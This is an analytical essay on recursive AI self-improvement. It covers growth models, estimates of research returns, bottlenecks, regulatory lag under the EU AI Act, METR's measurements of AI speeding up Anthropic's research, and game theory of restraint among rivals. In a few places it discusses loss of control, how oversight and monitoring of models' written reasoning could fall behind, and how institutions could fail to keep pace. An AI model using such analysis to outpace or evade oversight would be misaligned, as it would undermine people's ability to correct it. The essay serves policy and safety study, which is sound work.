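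1. After full automation, the researchers are programs. If software that is twice as efficient lets a company run twice as many of them on the same chips, research effort grows in proportion to software quality. With suitable units, R = A, and both start at 1.
2. Substituting A for R gives dA/dt = g₀ · A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, g = g₀ · A^(λ−β). It rises as A grows if λ is greater than β.
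4. Let the growth time be 1/g, which is how long A would take to increase by its present size at its present pace. Differentiating it and using step 3 gives a constant, −(λ−β). Therefore 1/g = 1/g₀ − (λ−β)·t.

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. The growth time falls by the same amount every year if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and lengthens if r is below 1. In the following illustration, g₀ is 1 per year, β is 0.6 and λ is 0.9, so r is 1.5 and the growth time falls by 0.3 years every year.

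| Time since full automation | Growth time | Pace compared with the start | Software quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 12 months | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 8.4 months | 1.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 4.8 months | 2.5 | 21 |
| 3 years | 1.2 months | 10 | about 2,150 |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end. If a problem grows in step with software quality and people take a year to correct it, it becomes about 3 times as large when it arises at the start and about 100 times as large when it arises two years later. Institutions that coped well in the first year could therefore fail in the third, even if they respond just as quickly.

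The early part of such a curve is also hard to recognise. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from epidemiology to compare the strength of the feedback with the rate at which progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements compound from one generation of AI to the next, and this can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast without compounding, for example because companies keep buying more chips.

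Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. If λ were 0.3 instead of 0.9, r would be 0.5 and the pace would fall to a quarter of its initial level within ten years, but software quality would still have increased about a hundredfold by then.

### What the estimates of r show

Chan and colleagues report historical estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Their estimate of a year and a half differs from the three years in the illustration because they use different inputs.

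| | Illustration | Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.9 | 1.40 |
| β | 0.6 | 1.01 |
| r = λ/β | 1.5 | 1.39 |
| λ − β | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Length of the first doubling | 7.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Time until the pace is tenfold | 36 months | about 17 months |

They get the faster result with the lower r. The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but the difference between λ and β determines how much shorter each doubling is than the last. In their calculation, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The starting pace matters even more. If the first doubling in the illustration took 4.5 months, the pace would be tenfold after about 22 months.

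The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for two of the three areas extend below 1, in one case to 0.38, so the data for those areas are compatible with progress that fades. The estimates also rely on rough proxies, such as measuring research effort by the number of people who publish papers.

A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that twice as many researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort as a reason for diminishing returns, and Ord, like most economists who use the model, takes λ to be at most 1. A likely explanation for the high estimate is that computing power grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the gains attributed to researchers came from chips. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would make r lower once the supply of chips stopped growing. Even if r is right and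 only λ is too high, setting λ to 1 lengthens the time to a tenfold pace from 17 months to about 23.

Other omissions could make the estimates of r too low. The estimates mostly ignore improvements developers make after a model's initial training. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, but a brilliant researcher may be able to do work that no number of mediocre ones could.

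Chan and colleagues roughly estimate that OpenAI's chips could run an automated workforce equivalent to 20 million human researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They calculate that the chips can generate about ten trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, but even a hundredth of 20 million would be far larger than any company's research staff.

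Taken literally, the equation makes software quality infinite after three years and four months in the illustration. Ord explains that this would not happen because each AI system takes some time, which he calls the generation time, to produce an improved successor. If the generation time has a minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any period, and each adds only a finite amount. He expects growth to speed up while automation shortens the generation time, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off at some limit.

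Some supporters of pacing want the law to require a minimum wait between models. Even with that wait, steady exponential growth could be far too fast for institutions. If software quality doubled every month, it would grow about 17-million-fold during a two-year lag in their response.

### Whether the loop already sustains itself

The estimates of r describe a future in which AI does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) examines whether today's partial automation is already enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, which it defines as one that AI systems could keep going without any growth in staff or computing power.

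In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a 1% gain in the efficiency of AI software leads to a further gain of about 0.6%. The first gain adds about 0.065 points to the best models' score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Since coding agents appeared, each extra point seems to have raised research productivity by about 9%, so 0.065 points raise it by about 0.6%. The researchers assume that a given percentage increase in research effort raises efficiency by the same percentage.

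For the acceleration to sustain itself, each 1% improvement would have to lead to at least another 1%, which would take a productivity gain of about 15% per point. If it leads to only 0.6%, that produces a further 0.35% or so, then about 0.2%, and the total, including the original 1%, eventually approaches 2.4%. AI would then more than double the effect of improvements that people make, but progress would fade if they stopped adding researchers and chips.

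The assumption about research effort amounts to an r of about 1, lower than the estimates that Chan and colleagues use. Cunningham and colleagues compare a threefold yearly gain in efficiency with about threefold yearly growth in research inputs, including computing for experiments. If r were exactly 1, full automation would keep progress at a constant rate without accelerating it, unless more capable systems contributed more than the same number of less capable ones.

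The 9% is a rough estimate based on engineers' reports of their own productivity. Technical workers in one survey reported gains ranging from 1.4-fold to twofold, while Anthropic's staff reported about fourfold with a later model. People may misjudge their own productivity, and finishing tasks faster does not always lead to faster discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR later found that Anthropic had probably doubled its pace. A rising return could explain this, but so could extra spending on computing.

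There is also a loop through the economy. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better AI. Cunningham and colleagues left this loop out of their calculation, partly because it is slower than the research loop, but it could push the whole process over the threshold even if the research loop alone did not.

### What could hold it back

The basic model includes diminishing returns in r but leaves out several other obstacles, of which limited computing power may be the most serious. Researchers test ideas by training small trial models, and a trial that is too small may be a poor guide to how an idea will work in the largest models. If useful trials must grow in proportion to the largest models, a company with a fixed stock of chips will be able to run fewer and fewer trials. Better software doesn't solve this, because it reduces the computing power needed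 for the trials and the large models by the same factor.

Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far additional research labour can replace computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues interpret the paper's limited data as showing that software alone could not drive an intelligence explosion if experiments must keep getting larger. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already extrapolate from some very small experiments, and AI might help them extrapolate more accurately. Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly assign teams different amounts of labour and computing power to see which matters more.

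Tasks that AI cannot do could hold back everything else. Suppose the computing needed to train a model is split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing at all, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such obstacles to produce growth spurts, which end when the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck. A spurt could still be dangerous, since a few months of very fast progress might outrun an institution that needs a year to respond.

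Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Data is a smaller obstacle in mathematics and programming, where AI systems can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed, than in biology, where they may have to wait for real experiments. AI research might therefore accelerate while hospitals and factories change much more slowly. That would give most institutions more time, but not those that oversee AI companies.

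The last obstacle is time, since the largest training runs can take three months or more. Developers can get around this by improving an existing model after its initial training, though nobody knows how much improvement this can bring. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much such delays would limit an acceleration.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the most general argument from time. An intelligent system can choose better experiments but cannot make a given experiment finish sooner. Suppose an ordinary researcher picks the best available idea 10% of the time and otherwise guesses, while a superintelligent one picks it 90% of the time. If one idea in ten is productive, the superintelligent researcher succeeds about 4.8 times as often. However rare productive ideas become, this advantage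 cannot exceed ninefold, the ratio of 90% to 10%.

Luuk, who works at Pfizer, tested the argument in a simulation in which agents search for useful discoveries. An agent that always chose the best idea needed about 9 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, but 902 when each test took a hundred times as long, as in a laboratory. In the quick setting, requiring an outside authority's approval for some steps cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. That agent wastes little time on bad ideas, so waiting for approval takes up a larger share of its total time.

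The simulation illustrates the argument but isn't independent evidence for it, because Luuk fixed the length of each test in advance. It also leaves out competition between developers, who have a reason to remove approval steps that slow them down. Real laboratories can run many experiments at once, and a better theory sometimes makes an experiment unnecessary. Still, intelligence alone probably couldn't make cells divide faster or shorten a ten-year study of side effects.

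Luuk concedes that the argument is much weaker for purely digital work. This is a large concession because AI research is mostly digital. Many of its experiments take minutes and the slowest take months, whereas drug trials take years. The physical world may therefore slow the spread of new medicines and weapons much more than it slows the loop that produces better AI. That would give people more time to deal with many of the consequences than to correct the process itself.

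### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to correct the course of AI by law, and its timetable is one measure of how long such correction takes.

| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | 0 |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 19 |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the main points | 32 |
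| August 2024 | The law enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply | 45 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines | 63 |
| December 2027 | Postponed duties begin for many high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 79 |
| August 2028 | Postponed duties begin for AI built into regulated products | 87 |

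A technology that doubles every seven months would double nine times in the 63 months from proposal to enforcement, and a problem that grew with it would become about 500 times as large. The 63-month figure overstates the lag because some rules applied earlier and companies began preparing before they had to, but it also leaves out the years of debate before the proposal.

General-purpose models are a fairer test of correction without foresight. The 2021 proposal had no specific rules for them, and lawmakers added some during the negotiations, as systems like ChatGPT became important. The Commission's power to fine came 44 months after ChatGPT's release, enough time for about 80-fold growth at a seven-month doubling time and 2,000-fold at four months. Yet lawmakers noticed a large change and altered a bill already under way, as defenders of trial and correction say institutions can.

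Negotiation accounts for only part of the delay. As the earlier table shows, two years passed between the law entering into force and the Commission gaining its power to fine makers of general-purpose models. A transition was reasonable because companies needed time to comply and regulators had to hire staff. The duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but lawmakers postponed them, partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow were not ready.

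One law is too little evidence to judge how fast governments act in general, and the next correction under the same law should take less time because the Commission can now investigate a company without waiting for new legislation. It can also adjust the computing threshold above which a model faces stricter rules. If it could deal with a new problem within six months, a problem that doubles every four months would grow less than threefold in that time.

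Chan and colleagues want governments to act faster by using AI in their own work and writing emergency plans for severe job losses, international crises and a loss of control. AI could help officials notice problems and draft rules sooner. It would do less to shorten consultations, notice periods and appeals, which take time because people need a chance to object. A government could cut these to save months, but it would be less likely to catch its own mistakes.

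## How well the process has been predicted and measured

A government with a year's warning could keep its consultations and appeals and still act in time. How much warning it can expect depends on the accuracy of forecasts, which researchers have tested far more thoroughly for ordinary technologies than for AI.

### Forecasting the cost of ordinary technologies

In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these two rules and four others on 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). They used hindcasting, which means making a forecast using only data from before a chosen past date and comparing it with what happened next. Wright's law was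 the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) examined how wrong such forecasts tend to be. They gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to beer and milk, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For each one, they calculated the average yearly change over six consecutive years of costs and projected it up to 20 years ahead. If a product's cost had fallen from 100 to 59 over five years, for example, they would assume it would keep falling by 10% a year and reach about 21 after another ten. They repeated this, moving forward one year at a time, and produced 6,391 forecasts in all.

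Such a forecast can go wrong in two ways. Unexpected events, such as a shortage, push the cost off its path, and later changes start from wherever it has ended up. The forecaster may also have misjudged the trend, and that mistake grows with every year of the forecast. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is proportional to:

τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from accumulated shocks and the second from the misjudged trend. With five yearly changes, they grow like this:

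| Years ahead | Shocks (τ) | Misjudged trend (τ²/5) | Typical error, compared with one year ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.9 times |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 times |
| 20 | 20 | 80 | 9.1 times |

When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, misjudging the trend adds more error than random shocks do. Longer records make the trend easier to estimate. With 16 yearly changes instead of five, the typical error of a 20-year forecast is about a third smaller.

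The real squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implies, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, the errors matched their predictions well, although progress was slightly slower than forecast at the longest horizons. This let them attach probabilities to forecasts. Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper every year since 1980, and they put the chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at roughly 5%. Expert opinion did worse in at least one case they mention. For several decades, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three.

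Nuclear power is also one of the 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond left out, because its cost had risen. They chose their 53 by looking at the whole record, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. So their results are good evidence about how far a technology will improve if it keeps improving, but weaker evidence about whether it will keep improving.

Farmer and Lafond also found that the technologies that improved fastest were the hardest to predict. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year and rarely departed much from that rate. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in a typical year, but a single year's change could easily differ from the average by a factor of two. They knew of no reason to expect this pattern, and suggested that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations. If the pattern holds for AI, forecasts will be least reliable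 when progress is fastest, which is also when people most want them.

### What a good forecast leaves out

Popper argued that nobody can predict the content of future discoveries, but cost forecasts like Farmer and Lafond's don't involve predicting it. Farmer and Lafond used no information about why any particular cost had changed. A cost trend combines many separate improvements. If one line of research fails, another may succeed, so the trend can be fairly steady even when nobody knows where the next improvement will come from.

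For the same reason, a successful forecast says little about causes. Suppose Wright is right and cost depends on total production, x:

c = a·x^(−b)

If production grows exponentially, so that x = e^(gt), then:

c = a·e^(−bgt)

Under Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, while under an experience curve it falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two rules give the same forecasts when production grows at a steady rate, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. Which rule is true may not matter to an investor, but it should matter to a government that wants to speed up a protective technology. Buying more of the technology will help if production itself drives costs down, but will achieve much less if the cause is research that would happen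 anyway.

Forecasts of which inventions will matter have done worse than forecasts of cost. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* judged MIT *Technology Review*'s predictions of breakthrough technologies to be poor, and suggested that forecasters would do better to watch components that had been improving rapidly for decades.

### The length of tasks that AI can complete

AI has no obvious equivalent of dollars per watt. The best-known substitute is the time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, the organisation that later investigated Anthropic's pace of development. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fitted a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the human completion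 time at which the model succeeds on half of tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon can do half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it may need only a few minutes to do them.

The horizon at first doubled about every seven months. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four. A tenfold increase, roughly from two days of work to a month, takes 23 months with a seven-month doubling time, 13 with a four-month one and 10 with a three-month one. Chan and colleagues use the three-month figure to suggest, tentatively, that AI could complete research projects lasting months by mid-2028.

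Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also found a clear acceleration in several other measures around the release in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. It warns that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have seen the same gains. Extrapolating the old trend at the start of 2024 would have given about threefold growth in horizons over twelve months, whereas the newer doubling times imply eight- to sixteenfold growth. Cost trends break in this way too, but Farmer and Lafond could average over dozens of technologies, and there is only one history of AI. The recent rate also rests on less than three years of data, and if AI progress behaves like the costs they studied, uncertainty about the trend will dominate any forecast that looks further ahead than that.

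A single model's time horizon is much less certain than the rate at which horizons grow. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. When a model can do nearly all of them, its estimated horizon depends on a handful of long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". With a four-month doubling time, that range covers about 15 months of progress.

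*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous contributor ErnestScribbler (2026), shows why the growth rate holds up better than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known, though some of these times come from very few attempts and a few are guesses. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time. The doubling time would change if the error were larger for longer tasks, for instance because METR had given the hardest ones to its best people. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that without more of METR's data.

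The time-horizon scale is also uneven, so a steady doubling time does not mean that AI is improving in equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a modest improvement, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger one.

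Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR compared the models with a small and unrepresentative sample of people, and lists differences between the tasks and real work that METR had acknowledged. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with others, and very few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that people can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That seems too strong, because the measure covers coding, which is a large part of AI research. But the differences are a good reason not to read a one-month horizon as the ability to do an employee's job for a month.

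METR addressed some of this in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did badly where success depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to research next takes this kind of judgement, so extrapolating from coding tasks could overstate how soon AI will run the whole research loop.

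### Forecasts that were too fast and too slow

People who forecast AI have both overestimated and underestimated its progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists and skilled general forecasters both gave AI less than a 10% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

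A more recent forecast failed within months. Researchers had measured the length of tasks that models can do without writing out their reasoning, and used data up to April 2026 to predict that it would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for Astra, OpenAI's September model, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of the wider range, eight minutes, is above the seven that the researchers had predicted for 2028. This matters for steering because people monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning.

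Forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR estimated a speed-up of about 2 times at Anthropic, although the low end of its range, 1.3, equals the high end of Greenblatt's.

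Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the larger error is to overestimate what AI can do. Using data that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI, Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart suggests. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than people had projected. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not published anything as detailed. This is a serious gap because METR found the acceleration at Anthropic.

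Commentators disagree about whether AI progress is ahead of or behind *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of this kind. The AI Futures Project published it in 2025 as a scenario of how AI might come to automate AI research. Thezvi thinks the speed-up METR found puts progress several months ahead of the scenario. Naam thinks progress on real research tasks is far behind it and that the gap is widening. Both could be right, since Thezvi is looking at how fast benchmark scores rise at a single company and Naam at the length of the tasks people can hand over to AI in practice.

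Expectations differ just as widely. Thezvi says that, by naive extrapolation, AI will be able to fully improve itself in less than a year, whereas Naam sees nothing in the real-world data to suggest that superintelligence is imminent. Much of the disagreement is about whether progress on tasks that a computer can grade carries over to tasks that need judgement. More data on existing benchmarks won't settle that, but companies could help by choosing real research tasks at random and recording how often AI completes them without human help.

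### Measuring the loop from inside

Companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic made these ratings using its own models, the same systems whose contribution it was measuring.

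Even if the 26% is accurate, it measures how much of the work AI leads, not how fast the work gets done. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole job would go about 1.35 times as fast. METR found a larger speed-up, and according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, most of it came from people using AI as a research assistant. An index of the work that AI leads would largely leave out that use.

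METR's study is the closest look outsiders have had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores, computing power, staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The results depended a good deal on the method.

| Way of measuring | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
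| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3 |
| Employees' reports of their own productivity, using the best internal model | About 12 times |

The last row comes from informal polls and interviews. If staff were twelve times as productive but progress only doubled, something other than their work, such as computing power for experiments, must be limiting research. Alternatively, they may be overestimating their productivity. Either way, staff surveys are a poor guide to how fast the process is moving.

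In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI, and says other factors were probably more important in late 2025. Readers have to take much of this on trust because, according to METR, Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but thezvi notes that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts.

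Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him defending them on the grounds that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He may well be right, because knowing what drives the loop also helps people speed it up.

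### A threshold inside the margin of error

According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, the company said it did not believe its models had reached that point.

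In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR later wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration also appeared to have been crossed.

Anthropic and METR could disagree in good faith, because a twofold speed-up falls well inside the interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data are compatible with a company that has some way to go before reaching that threshold and with one that passed it months ago. A threshold is useful only if people can measure the quantity more precisely than that, or if they agree beforehand to act on the upper end of the range. They could do the second now, but it would cause some false alarms.

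The review also came late. METR published it on 5 November, almost four months after the date of the models it covered. By then, Anthropic had finished training at least two newer models.

Outsiders who relied on public information would have been even further behind. Thezvi points out that if the chart showed only released models, one could argue that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The sustained acceleration became visible when METR added unreleased models that Anthropic was using internally.

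### Strong on trends, weak on the present

People can best predict where a process will go when they forecast a consistently measured quantity no more than a few years ahead. The growth rate of METR's time horizons for AI systems has held up in most reanalyses, and simple trends have predicted costs well for dozens of technologies. Forecasts fail at turning points such as the one in 2024, and they are of little use for predicting which discoveries will come or what society will do with them.

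Less is known about how the growth process works. METR's 80% figure is tentative, the estimates of r are consistent with growth either accelerating or fading, and nobody has shown how much being good at coding helps with choosing what to research. A regulator can tolerate some of this ignorance if it can detect errors and correct them quickly.

The mathematics of control requires knowledge of a process's present state, which people outside the companies mostly lack. They learn how much of the loop runs without people, and how fast it is going, months late and largely from the companies' own figures. Understanding is weakest where steering needs it most, but this may also be the easiest kind of understanding to improve. It requires no new discovery, because much of the evidence is already on the companies' computers. Mandatory reporting would give regulators more of that evidence, though each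 company will hesitate to reveal anything its rivals could use.

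## Whether rivals can act together

A company that reveals what drives its progress, or waits before using its newest model, puts itself at a disadvantage while its rivals share the benefit. A state that keeps a treaty while another cheats is in the same position. Steering a process collectively therefore depends on people holding back when they could gain by going ahead. Game theorists have worked out when people are likely to do so.

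### Two games

Suppose that A and B are rival developers, and that each can hold back or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone don't solve it, because each side would gain by breaking its promise.

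Now suppose that racing alone costs the racer 2 points, for instance because other countries impose sanctions.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, while any of them could leave to chase a hare. Neither side gains by racing while the other holds back, or by holding back while the other races, so the outcome depends on what each expects of the other. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. Confidence is harder to reach in a larger group. If a company has five rivals and each is 90% likely to hold back, independently of the others, the chance that all five will is 59%. At 80% each, it is 33%.

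Verification can turn the first game into the second. If inspectors catch a lone racer with probability q, and the penalty is F, racing alone is worth 4 − qF on average. Holding back together is worth 3, so it is better than racing alone once qF is more than 1. A penalty of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of lone racers, and a penalty of 5 is enough if they catch more than a fifth.

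Side payments reward rivals for holding back rather than punishing those who don't. If A gave B slightly more than 1 point, B would be persuaded to hold back when A does, and A could still benefit if it valued the agreement much more than B did.

Fear of a disaster that would hit both sides can also change the game. Suppose that any race, whether one side runs or both, has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that costs each side 20 points. This takes 2 points off every cell of the first table except the one where both hold back. Racing alone is then worth 2, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Both sides have to believe the risk is high enough, though, because a player who puts the chance at 1% subtracts only 0.2 and still prefers to race.

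Rivals who face each other month after month can also punish cheating without a treaty, by going back to racing when they discover it. Suppose that each month has the payoffs in the first table, and that each side gives next month a weight of δ relative to this one. A cheat who escapes notice for k months gets 4 a month during that time and 1 a month afterwards, compared with a steady 3 for holding back. Holding back is at least as good if:

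3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^k, or δ^k ≥ 1/3

If there is a 20% chance each month that someone wins the contest for good, δ is about 0.8, and rivals have to detect cheating within four months. If the chance is 50%, they have only one month.

An intelligence explosion could make restraint harder for rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might use one to turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive lead, and that rivals who expected this might threaten or attack it first. The prospect of a decisive lead gives each state more reason to race while others hold back, and once one state has that lead, the others have no later chance to punish it.

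### Five cases of restraint

People have agreed to hold back before, with mixed results.

| Case | What they restrained | How anyone checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Experiments that combine genes from different organisms | Colleagues, local committees and funders | Held until authorities relaxed the rules |
| Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987 | Making and using chemicals that destroy ozone | National reports and air samples | Held, with one large known breach |
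| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Inspectors who account for nuclear material | Mostly held |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force from 1975 | Developing, making and storing biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union broke it on a vast scale |
| Heritable genome editing, mainly since 2015 | Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | National laws and professional scrutiny | Held, apart from one known experiment |

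In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new kinds of antibiotic resistance. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California the following February. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants, then relaxed them over the next few years as no evidence of harm appeared.

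The temptation to cheat was fairly small because the pause lasted only months and most laboratories depended on public money. Even so, researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA in 1977 before the institutes had certified it.

Some countries stood to gain from cutting chlorofluorocarbons whatever others did, so the Montreal Protocol was not a prisoner's dilemma for them. American officials expected the benefits of preventing skin cancer to far exceed what the United States would spend on replacing the chemicals, even if it acted alone. Poorer countries had less reason to join, so the treaty gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members agreed to pay into a fund to help them switch. Members also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that this changed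 countries' incentives, because once enough had joined, a country would lose more by staying out than by joining.

Scientists could detect banned gases in the atmosphere even if those breaking the ban falsified their reports. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, so members learned of the breach about six years after it began. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

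Nuclear restraint has been less complete. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without the weapons accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. Five states may keep their weapons but promise to work towards disarmament. American pressure and guarantees of protection also helped stop allies such as South Korea from building a bomb.

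Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency mainly track nuclear material, which is much easier than tracking ideas. They aim to detect the loss of about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb. They missed a secret programme that Iraq ran in the 1980s, partly at a site they visited, because they checked only what Iraq had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme, the agency sought wider powers, but these apply only in countries that accept them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

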